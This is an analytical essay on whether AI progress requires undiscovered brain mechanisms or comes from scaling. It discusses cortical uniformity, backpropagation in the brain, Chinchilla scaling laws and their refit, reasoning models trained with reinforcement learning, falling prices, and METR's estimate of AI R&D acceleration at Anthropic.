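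A later program, AlphaGo Zero, provided a better test. Its network alone, choosing moves without searching ahead, had a playing-strength rating of 3,055, according to *How uniform is the neocortex?*, an essay on the LessWrong forum. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion 5–0 was rated 3,144, so the network alone should win more than a third of its games against that version. A learned function could therefore play formidable Go without search. Darwiche was still right that search contributed a great deal, since it raised AlphaGo Zero's rating to 5,185.

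Language models are stronger evidence against the idea that deep learning had reproduced only perception. DiCarlo's 2018 list of things no artificial system could do included inferring what other people believe, using language to communicate and writing poetry. Ullman's 2019 examples of harder tasks included describing an image in words, judging humour and detecting sarcasm. Language models now do all of these to a useful standard, and nobody first had to work out how the brain does them.

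A defender can reply that the models do these things without real understanding. LeCun argued this at Brown in April 2026, saying that systems that manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He may be right that human-like intelligence needs a different approach. But the reply is weaker than the claim it replaces, because it doesn't specify which tasks will stay out of reach.

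### Evidence that the cortex is uniform

The skyscraper comparison assumes that different kinds of thinking use different algorithms. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle suggested instead that all regions of the neocortex, the part of the brain responsible for perception, language and other higher functions, perform the same basic operation. He inferred this from their similar layers, cell types and internal connections. Whether a region handles sight or hearing would then depend on what it connects to, not on how it works.

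The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that rerouted signals from the eyes of infant ferrets to the auditory cortex, which developed into a working visual system. *How uniform is the neocortex?* also describes several other cases. Cats that see only horizontal edges early in life cannot make out vertical ones later. Blind people use their visual cortex to read Braille or to find their way by the echoes of clicks. One man had the entire left half of his brain surgically removed at age five, yet he finished college and had above-average intelligence.

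None of this is conclusive. The cortex might develop as stem cells do, starting out alike and then specialising according to their surroundings, with the genome holding one ready-made response to visual signals and another to sound. The rewired ferrets did not see as well as normal ones. Specialised regions also appear in the same places in nearly everyone. Supporters of a uniform cortex can reply that signals from the eyes always arrive at the same spot, but injuries are harder for them to explain. People who lose the small area that responds to faces have permanent difficulty recognising them, although a general learner might be expected to retrain another area.

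A post by Jacob Cannell, which the essay credits as an inspiration, describes the brain as a universal learning machine. In this view, the brain starts with a general learning procedure, a reward system and a small library of innate circuits, and learns everything else from experience. If he is right, success at vision was a much bigger advance than copying one part of the brain, because whatever learns to see could also learn to do most other things.

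The essay reasonably takes one method's success at recognising images, producing speech and playing Go as evidence for a uniform cortex. An optimist can't then use the uniform cortex as fresh evidence that deep learning is general, because that would count the same evidence twice. Only the ferrets and the other biological cases can serve as fresh evidence. A uniform cortex might also run an algorithm that deep learning lacks. One reader of the essay, who agreed that the cortex is general, thought it works by searching for a model of the world that would explain its sensory input, which ordinary networks do not do. So if Mountcastle was right, the number of discoveries still to be made may be small, but it isn't necessarily zero.

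### What evolution supplies before birth

Many young animals have almost no time to learn. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig burrows like those of their biological parents. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) uses examples like these to argue for innate wiring, and concludes that the search for a cleverer learning algorithm may be misdirected. One system for answering questions about pictures trained on more than ten million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every few seconds, day and night, for a year to get as many.

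Zador also explains why evolution would favour innate skill. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level from birth, while a rival starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If nothing else differs, more of the first species will survive that month and breed. Learning pays off when the world changes within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

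The genome cannot simply contain a wiring diagram, though. The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 10³ connections each. Picking one target out of 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37, bits of information, so a full list would need:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 37 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters, which at two bits each makes 6 × 10⁹ bits, or less than a gigabyte. A list of the brain's connections would need about 600,000 times as much space. (Zador puts the factor at a million or more, but the argument is the same.) The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and suspects that it helps, because only fairly general rules can fit in the genome.

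People who disagree with Zador can also use this arithmetic. Whatever evolution supplies has to fit into less than a gigabyte, and much of that is needed to keep cells alive. A network with a hundred billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. A short set of rules can still be very hard to find, and evolution tested its rules on what Zador estimates to be quadrillions of individuals. But training doesn't have to find the same rules, only some set of weights that performs the task.

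Zador half concedes this by suggesting that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name as supervised learning for what networks do. A newborn animal starts with the results of hundreds of millions of years of selection, while a network usually starts with random weights, so its training has to supply what an animal gets from both evolution and childhood. Comparing a network's training data with what one child sees and hears is therefore a little unfair.

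Ullman shows how little innate structure might be enough. In a model he developed with colleagues, an infant starts with a detector for one simple event, a moving thing that makes another thing move. The moving thing is usually a hand, so the infant can use the detector to learn to recognise hands. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so the infant can then use hands to learn to follow a gaze, which helps it work out what people want. Ullman thought researchers might find such starting points by studying the brain or by writing programs that discover them from scratch, but in 2019 he considered the second approach poorly understood.

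Zador was wrong about the order of progress. He wrote that networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense, and he doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce even the intelligence of a spider. He recommended aiming for a mouse first, because he thought the human brain uses no fundamentally new principles and language might come fairly easily after that. Language came first instead. His argument holds up better for physical skills, where robots are still poor, and for efficiency, because language models need far more text than any child hears. Innate wiring seems to be a shortcut that engineers can replace with more training when data is plentiful, as it is for text. They did the same with transformers in vision. The shortcut may be harder to replace when data is scarce or slow to collect.

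### How much a single neuron computes

Another reason for pessimism is that the units themselves may be too simple. In a 2015 blog post, Tim Dettmers criticised the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that computers would match the brain's processing power by about 2020 and human intelligence by about 2030. Kurzweil had estimated the brain's power by multiplying the number of neurons by the number of connections each one has and by a firing rate of about 200 pulses a second. Dettmers argued that this calculation left out most of what neurons do.

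His main example was the dendrites, the branches that collect a neuron's incoming signals. A branch that builds up enough charge can produce its own spike, which amplifies signals in neighbouring branches and sometimes makes the whole cell fire. Dettmers wrote that, with these spikes included, a single neuron is about as complex as a convolutional network with two convolutional layers. He treated his estimate as a lower bound, because it ignored the proteins and genes that also change how a neuron responds. He concluded that a technological singularity, meaning runaway progress driven by machines smarter than people, was unlikely this century.

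Estimates of this kind are very loose. Dettmers says the adult brain has about 10 trillion connections, but he also says the cerebrum has a quarter of the brain's 86 billion neurons, each with at least 5,000 connections. That would be more than 100 trillion connections in the cerebrum alone.

A bigger problem is that the computation needed to simulate a neuron may have little to do with the computation needed to do its job. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher, made this point to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025). A computer can rescale all of a unit's weights with one instruction, but a cell has no central controller, so it needs molecular machinery to send messages to the nucleus and back. Marblestone thinks most of this activity carries out the learning algorithm and adds little to it. He allows for exceptions,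 such as some cells in the cerebellum that seem to store the delay between a flash of light and a puff of air to the eye, so that the eyelid closes on time.

Language models support Marblestone here, since their units are as simple as the ones Dettmers compared unfavourably with neurons. A machine can evidently write an essay or a computer program without whatever dendrites contribute. Dendrites might still help explain how the brain runs on 20 watts.

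### Whether the brain uses backpropagation

Neuroscientists have doubted since the 1980s that the brain could learn as deep networks do. In *Where are the cores in this thing?*, Gardner recalls a much-discussed commentary comparing the two by Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. One difficulty appears even in the tiny network with weights of 0.5 and 3. To find the slope for the middle unit, training multiplied the slope at the output, 2, by the second weight, 3. A computer can use the same weight in both directions, but a nerve connection carries signals only one way. The brain would need a second connection of the same strength running backwards, and its actual backward connections are far less symmetrical than that.

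This problem led Hinton to give up on the idea for a decade, according to *Brains and backprop*, a 2018 essay that summarises his replies to the critics. Then, in 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues at DeepMind found that a network could learn about as well with fixed, random weights on the way back, as long as their signs were right and the network had a way to keep its values in range. Suppose the backward connection in the small network has a strength of 1 when it should be 3. The slope for the first weight then comes out as 4 instead of 12, so the resulting step is too small but still goes downhill.

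Hinton answered other objections too. Most human learning comes without labels, but networks can also learn without them. Neurons send all-or-nothing pulses, but their average rate can represent a number. A neuron would also have to signal both what it has detected and how wrong it was, and Hinton suggested that the rate of change in its activity could carry the error. There is some evidence against this. Some patients with brain damage can see that a car is in a new place without seeing it move, which suggests that separate neurons represent a quantity and its change. Hinton's replies show at most that the brain could use something like backpropagation. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, a 2019 review, still described how it might do so as a key open question.

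*Brains and backprop* argues that whether the brain uses backpropagation should affect forecasts. If it does, engineers and evolution found the same solution, and not much may be missing. If evolution could have produced backpropagation but produced something else, then something better probably exists, and human-level AI may have to wait until someone finds it. If evolution could never have produced it, just as it has never produced an animal with wheels, then we can infer little from its absence from the brain. One commenter objected that the relevant question is whether the brain does gradient descent, since backpropagation is only one way of calculating the gradient. Another pointed out that two learners could share an algorithm and still differ in what they know at the start, which is Zador's concern.

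The essay also assumes that the brain is the better learner. By 2023 Hinton had come to think that backpropagation might be better than the brain's method, because language models hold far more general knowledge than any one person with roughly a hundredth as many connections.

Which learning algorithm is better depends on whether connections or experience is scarcer. Eighty years is about 2.5 billion seconds, so a brain with 10¹⁴ connections has about 40,000 of them for every second of its life. A language model has far fewer connections and learns from vastly more text. An algorithm that is good at packing a lot of data into a small network could easily be worse at learning from three examples. Hinton's observation undermines the assumption that engineers who fail to find the brain's algorithm will be stuck with an inferior one, but it doesn't show that backpropagation can do everything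 the brain's algorithm can.

### Reward signals and the brain's two subsystems

Marblestone thinks the important secret is what a network should be learning to do. He argues in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* that AI researchers have paid much less attention to this than to network designs and learning rules, which they have substantially mastered. Language models train on a mathematically simple goal, such as predicting the next word. Evolution may have equipped the brain with many specific goals, which apply to different regions at different ages.

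He draws on Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, who divides the brain into two parts. *Two subsystems*, revised in January 2026, assigns more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, to a learning subsystem that starts out knowing nothing useful. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a steering subsystem, which holds innate reflexes and determines what counts as a reward.

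The difficulty is that the genome cannot specify in advance what any particular person will learn. Marblestone gives the example of a spider. The steering subsystem has its own crude visual system, which makes a person flinch when something small and dark scuttles towards them. Elsewhere in the brain, a group of neurons learns to predict the flinch from what the cortex was doing just before it. Connections from neurons that help with the prediction survive, and the others weaken. Some of the neurons that help respond to the idea of a spider, so the words "there's a spider on your back" are soon enough to cause alarm, although the genome contains nothing about words. Byrnes calls these predictors Thought Assessors and thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of them.

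This would help explain how a small genome can produce a capable animal, because a list of rewards takes up much less room than a wiring diagram. Some indirect evidence supports it. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate number of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if the cortex is a repeating structure that learns and the older regions contain many separate, purpose-built circuits. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which could deliver different training signals. Marblestone admits that the details of the theory are far from validated.

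But a missing mechanism limits AI only if AI needs it, and Marblestone's position on this is milder than the title of his interview suggests. Language models learned language without the social instincts, such as an interest in eye contact, that human infants seem to rely on to get started. Developers also train the models by rewarding every step of a successful attempt at a problem, without estimating how promising each intermediate position was. Marblestone called this a "dumb form" of reinforcement learning, cruder than the method behind the Atari programs, and found it slightly crazy that it works. He told Patel that he wasn't strongly claiming that language models can't reach human-level AI, which he guessed was perhaps ten years away. He also said that he had not worked on AI since language models took off.

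According to Marblestone, Byrnes worries that a machine may need very little of the steering subsystem to be intelligent but much more of it to care about people. If Byrnes is right, the part of the brain that is still poorly understood has more to do with an AI's motives than with its abilities, so the gap in understanding gives little reason to forecast slow progress.

Byrnes does think that language models have serious limits. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* he proposes testing whether an AI can start a company and build it over several years to a billion dollars of annual revenue without human help. He thought the models of the time fell absurdly short. He also argues that language models get most of their ability from imitating people, and so struggle to work things out beyond what people have already done. In a remark that a reader quoted on Astral Codex Ten in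 2026, he doubts that developers can turn the later stages of training into real continual learning, in which a system keeps learning while in use.

These objections are more precise than the older ones, but the argument from imitation is weakest where a program can check the answer. A model trained with rewards for correct proofs or working code can, in principle, find solutions that no person has written. The company test also takes years to run, which limits its use for spotting progress early. Other researchers see a smaller gap between networks and brains. A comment under *Foom & Doom 1*, another of Byrnes's essays, quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge's view that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex".

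Someone can believe in an undiscovered algorithm without expecting superintelligence to be far off. Byrnes, for example, thinks the brain runs a kind of reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet, but he expects a superintelligent machine built on its principles in 5 to 25 years. He admits it could be sooner or later.

### From copying a brain to building a mind

The supply of mechanisms to copy may not be shrinking. What engineers can copy depends on what neuroscientists can measure, and measurement is getting cheaper. Marblestone cites an estimate of several billion dollars for the first complete wiring map of a mouse brain, and says that a project backed by his organisation aims to cut the cost to the low tens of millions, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. A wiring map also falls well short of explaining how a brain works. Researchers know that the worm *C. elegans*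 has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, yet Marblestone still lists simulating a worm among the things neuroscientists ought to attempt.

Even if engineers did run out of parts of the brain to copy, the pessimistic conclusion would still depend on the unstated assumption that they can't build what they can't copy. Aeroplanes are the usual counterexample, since they fly without flapping. But Zador points out that an aeroplane, though faster than a bird and able to carry far more, can't dive into the water to catch a fish or swoop silently on a mouse. He thinks that what people call general intelligence is a very specialised set of human abilities, and that only a machine with a structure similar to the brain's could match all of them.

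This may be true of a machine that has to match people at everything, but it is much less persuasive as a forecast about useful work. An employer who wants a contract drafted doesn't need a machine that learned to read as a child does. Gardner describes the powerful networks developed since the 1980s as effective but "non-neuromorphic", meaning that their design does not follow the brain's, and suggests that closer imitation might help with the kinds of problem that brains evolved to solve. Evolution produced the brain by trial and error, which counts against the view that building something requires understanding it.

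Language models learned to write without a mechanism copied from the brain, so premise 3 holds only as a claim about the resources needed to do without one. Where engineers can't copy one of evolution's shortcuts, they have to make up for it with more data, more compute, or a reward that a program can calculate. That will be practical for some tasks but may not be for others, and how little neuroscientists know about the brain is a poor guide to which tasks those are.

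## Whether scaling laws show general progress

Scaling laws estimate how much a model will improve with a given increase in data or compute. They are the best quantitative evidence for the optimistic reading, whose third premise is that larger networks and more data will supply most of what is still missing. But the improvement they estimate is in predicting the next piece of text, so an optimist must also show that a model does better work when it predicts text more accurately.

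### How researchers measure a scaling law

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its error on one token, called the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text.

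Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that a language model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text, falls along a smooth curve as the model grows. They advised a developer with ten times as much compute to make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Many developers followed this advice, and they trained several of the largest models of the next two years on about 300 billion tokens each.

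Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested the advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text. At DeepMind, they trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion weights on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one set of runs, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. For each budget, an intermediate size had the lowest loss, because smaller models lacked capacity and larger ones used up the compute before training on enough text. These results implied that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, each by about 3.2 times when compute grows tenfold.

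Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a single formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the predicted loss, N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since text is never fully predictable. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from limited training text. The researchers chose the constants A, B, a and b to fit their results. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

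DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. Its size term is 406.4 divided by 280 billion to the power 0.34, or 0.052. Its text term is 410.7 divided by 300 billion to the power 0.28, or 0.251. Adding 1.69 gives a loss of 1.99. For a model a quarter of the size, with 70 billion weights, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term rises to 0.083, but the text term falls to 0.163, and the loss drops to 1.94. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the two models need roughly the same compute.

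DeepMind trained the smaller model, Chinchilla, which beat Gopher on nearly every test. The constants in the formula were less reliable than the advice, though. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
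| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| a | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| b | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Predicted loss, Gopher | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Predicted loss, Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Best number of tokens per weight | about 70 | about 20 |

DeepMind's fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 then inflated the text term by about 13%. The corrected formula puts the best ratio at about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio DeepMind had used for Chinchilla based on its other methods. It also halves the predicted gap between the two models and raises the loss floor, so less of the remaining loss is avoidable than the published constants implied.

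The formula summarises particular experiments rather than stating a law of nature. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that, for Gopher's compute budget, the best model size in DeepMind's results is 40 billion weights on one collection of web text and 73 billion on another. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes DeepMind's data well, but that when fitted only to smaller runs it predicts larger ones poorly, and does worse as the gap in compute widens. The advice to scale model size and text together is more robust. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that it depends only on a and b being nearly equal, whatever the other constants are.

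### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, who helped develop temporal-difference learning, drew on 70 years of AI research to argue that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that depend on human knowledge, and by a wide margin. Chess researchers had tried to build masters' knowledge into their programs, but a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. Go followed the same course about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones.

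Sutton thought the lesson was bitter because building in knowledge always helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but later it reaches a plateau and the breakthrough comes from search or learning on a larger scale. He considered the contents of minds hopelessly complex and wanted researchers to build methods that could discover those contents themselves. This contradicts the pessimistic reading, in which progress depends on understanding a mechanism well enough to copy it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, takes a similar view in *AI in 2030*, which calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress". Bio Anchors, a forecast of human-level AI based on compute trends, also takes this view.

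The essay relies on examples that suit its argument, and it is easier to tell in hindsight which methods were general. Convolutional networks, for instance, used a lot of compute but also had knowledge about images built into their structure. The essay also gives no dates, and a method can be the right one to scale up but still need more compute than anyone will have for decades.

Sutton doubts that language models are a good example of his essay's argument. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they learn what a person would say, not what will happen if they act. He did not count predicting the next word as a real goal because it has no effect on the world, and he objected that the models do not learn from events while people are using them. He agreed that they use enormous amounts of compute, but they also absorb enormous amounts of human knowledge, an approach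 his essay warned against. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel replied that training on text could be a useful starting point for such learning. If Patel is right, language models and Sutton's preferred approach are successive stages of one method, and developers have largely worked on that assumption for the last two years.

### Whether lower loss means more ability

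Chinchilla is a fairly clean test because it used about the same compute as Gopher and a very similar design. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Human forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023 to be 63.4%, and Chinchilla passed that more than a year early. So a predicted drop in loss of a few hundredths came with a substantial gain in knowledge of law, medicine and many other subjects, although nobody had trained the model separately on them.

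Chinchilla did better than Gopher on average, but it did worse in four MMLU subjects (college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios) and on four of 62 tasks in another collection, including mathematical induction and judging logical arguments. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but five of the eight involve mathematics or formal reasoning, the abilities that pessimists thought hardest to get from prediction. Lower loss also made little difference to how often the model produced toxic text.

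The loss can be a poor guide to difficult work because it is an average over all tokens. Most tokens in a mathematical proof are routine, and only a few depend on finding the right idea, so a model can greatly improve its average just by predicting the routine ones better. A small, smooth improvement in prediction can also produce what looks like a sudden new ability. If a model must get all ten steps of a task right, it succeeds about 11% of the time at 80% accuracy per step and about 60% of the time at 95%.

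A scaling law gives a developer good reason to expect that a larger model will be better at something, but it doesn't identify what. The optimistic reading is right only if the gains are broad and extend to reasoning. Chinchilla's results mostly support the claim that the gains are broad, but in 2022 they mostly did not extend to reasoning.

### What each further gain costs

The formula implies diminishing returns. With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's loss is 0.157 above the floor. To halve that gap, a developer would have to make the model seven times as large and train it on seven times as much text, using 49 times the compute. Halving it again would take another 49-fold increase in compute and lower the loss by only half as much.

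Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, made the best-known case that the growing need for compute would stop progress. Statistical theory implies that dividing the error by k takes at least k² times as much data. Flexible networks also need to grow with their data, so compute should rise by a factor of at least k⁴. The researchers collected figures from more than 1,000 papers and found that in practice the factor was at least k⁹, so halving the error rate took more than 500 times the compute (2⁹ = 512). A 2018 network made half as many errors as the 2012 ImageNet winner but used about 1,000 times the compute, and faster chips provided only a sixfold increase.

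Thompson and colleagues then extended the curve to an error rate of 5% on ImageNet. (They must have meant the error rate for first guesses, because networks had already got below 5% on the easier top-five measure in 2015.) Training such a network would take 10²⁸ operations, cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month. They did not expect anyone to pay for it, and argued that researchers would have to find more efficient methods or accept much slower progress.

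Nobody ran that experiment. By 2023 the best published networks were still wrong about 9% of the time on their first guess, and the target had lost much of its meaning, since Curtis Northcutt and colleagues had found in 2021 that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were mistaken. The leading companies had moved on to language models and spent heavily on those instead. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million for 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* gives a guess of about 10²⁷ operations for training Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. If that is right, Anthropic has already come within a factor of ten of the amount Thompson and colleagues used as an example of an absurd requirement.

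Their arithmetic was sound, but they misjudged what the compute would make possible. They considered whether a single system could learn from varied data and serve many purposes, and concluded that this was far off because image networks failed when objects appeared at unfamiliar angles. Language models turned out to be systems of that kind. Ten billion dollars is far too much to pay for a slightly better image classifier, but it may be worth paying for a model that can program, translate and answer medical questions. Still, companies cannot keep multiplying their budgets at this rate for long, so the objection may still apply to the part of progress that comes from spending.

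### Whether text will run out

Text is harder to get than compute. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 10 trillion weights should train on 216 trillion tokens. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, after allowing for quality and some repetition. They expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032. Halving Chinchilla's avoidable loss three times would take 480 trillion tokens, more than the whole stock.

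Developers have also been using more text than the formula recommends. Its ratio of 20 tokens per weight gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but it ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A small model trained on far more text can be nearly as good as a larger one and need much less compute to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Meta trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per weight.

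The limit is less strict than these figures suggest. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that a model could be trained on the same text up to four times with almost no penalty compared with fresh text, although further repetition eventually added nothing. Selecting the text carefully also helps. These measures only stretch a finite supply, and a developer relying on the 2022 recipe alone would by now have good reason to worry, but developers changed the recipe before the text ran out.

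### Learning by trial and error, and reasoning at run time

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Its accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each problem. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how to train such a model.

DeepSeek started from a model that had already learned to predict text. The model attempts a problem several times, and a program checks each final answer. Suppose two of eight attempts are right. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the average reward is 0.25. The two right attempts are 0.75 above the average, so training adjusts the weights to make every token in them more likely. The six wrong attempts are 0.25 below it, so training makes their tokens less likely, by a smaller amount. (DeepSeek's version also rescales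 these numbers.) Nobody has to write out a solution or identify which steps were good. After thousands of rounds, the model wrote longer chains of reasoning, checked its own work and went back when an approach failed. Its accuracy on a demanding American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. When it tried each problem many times and gave its most common answer, it reached 86.7%.

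This weakened two of the objections. A model's attempts at problems are a new source of training data that grows with compute and doesn't depend on how much people have written. The largest gains came in mathematics and programming, close to where Chinchilla's lower loss had helped least. The 2022 formula has no term for the compute used for trial and error in training or for reasoning at run time, so it now accounts for only part of what a model can do.

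How strongly this supports the optimistic reading depends on what counts as a new idea. Reinforcement learning and search are decades old, and Sutton named search and learning in his essay as the two methods that scale without limit. But only enlarging the models of 2022 would not have produced these results so soon, and perhaps not at all. Karnofsky's 2016 guess that one to three more breakthroughs might be needed looks more accurate than the stronger claim that size is enough.

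The method is also limited because it needs a program that can tell good answers from bad, which is easy for equations but hard for business plans or essays. Sutton's complaint still partly applies, since most of these models stop learning once their developers release them.

### The falling price of a given score

Reasoning at run time makes each answer more expensive, but the price of reaching a given standard has fallen. For Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found the cheapest model that could reach a certain score on each of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The price of reaching that score fell by about 47% a quarter. At that rate, about 8% of the original price (0.53⁴) is left after a year, a 13-fold fall.

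In January 2025, one of OpenAI's o3 models could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The price of reaching a given score fell faster in mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold a year, than in games, at 7- to 10-fold. Prices drop 75-fold a year when a score is first reached, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

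Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one analysis in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2-fold on another. Falling prices may also overstate technical progress. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that AI companies have been running at a loss, so investor subsidies could explain part of the fall. Another reader noted that real work includes retries and human checking, whose cost is unlikely to fall nearly as fast. But Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that models anyone could run on a home graphics card trailed the best ones by a year or less, which subsidies can't easily explain.

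Prices can fall while budgets rise. Any given score becomes cheap soon after a model first reaches it, but the next score up requires a larger investment than the last. Thompson and colleagues described the rising investment and underestimated the fall in price. However, their figures were for the cost of training, and the 13-fold fall is in the price of answers, so it cannot simply be subtracted from their projections.

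### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

Researchers develop efficient methods, and by 2026 AI was doing part of the research. The nonprofit METR spent 11 weeks between August and October examining how much difference this made at Anthropic, using internal data and about 15 interviews. Its main public measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier pace, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

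METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. This matters because *Over eight months of progress in two* had suggested that the jump with Claude Mythos might be temporary because it came from one unusually large model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could be consistent with a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but he finds this hard to believe given the unreleased models.

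The estimate is less secure than its confidence interval implies. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic's earlier progress had been comparatively slow, which makes its recent progress look more dramatic. Outsiders also cannot check the strongest evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the investigators had found most informative.

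Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates what a doubling in the rate of progress would imply. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Effective compute grows through more training compute and better algorithms. If each supplied half of the old growth and compute kept growing as before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Improving algorithms takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, it has to speed up ninefold (three squared). Cotra estimates about tenfold, because researchers find the easiest ideas first and each new one takes more work.

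Anthropic's staff gave estimates as high as twelvefold in informal polls, which Cotra takes as support. METR gave the polls little weight and found that AI systems had not yet independently carried out any major, high-impact model-training task. Cotra's figure is also only as reliable as the simple model behind it. A much smaller speed-up would be enough if algorithms contributed more to past growth than the model assumes, or if AI helps researchers waste less compute on bad experiments.

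If the acceleration is real, the optimistic reading is stronger than it was in 2016, because AI can now help find the missing advances. But METR measured progress mainly on tasks with clear answers, where reinforcement learning improves performance most directly. Models could be getting better at those tasks twice as fast as before while their time horizons, the lengths of task they can complete, grow much more slowly in fields with no automatic way to check the work.

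## Whether success carries over from one kind of task to another

The two readings disagree about whether a model that improves at one kind of task should also improve at others. On the pessimistic reading, a good imitation of the visual cortex would not help with law or algebra. In 2026, language models helped to prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics, but they still fell short of a small research group's standard for its routine work.

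### The common factor in benchmark scores

Psychologists have long faced the same question about people. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, and he developed factor analysis to describe the pattern. Researchers now apply it to benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which they score and compare AI systems. With a single factor, the method assumes:

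score = benchmark average + (loading × factor) + remainder

Each model has one value of the factor across all benchmarks, and each benchmark has one loading, which is how strongly its scores depend on the factor. The method fits these numbers to minimize the differences between predicted and actual scores. If the factor explains 80% of the variation, knowing each model's value cuts the squared error in guessing its scores by 80%, compared with always guessing the benchmark average.

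A high share means the benchmarks rank models in much the same order. Suppose there are ten benchmarks with equally spread-out scores, and every pair has the same correlation r, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In principal component analysis, which is similar to factor analysis, the share explained by one dimension is (1 + 9r)/10. This share is 10% if the benchmarks are unrelated and 82% if r is 0.8.

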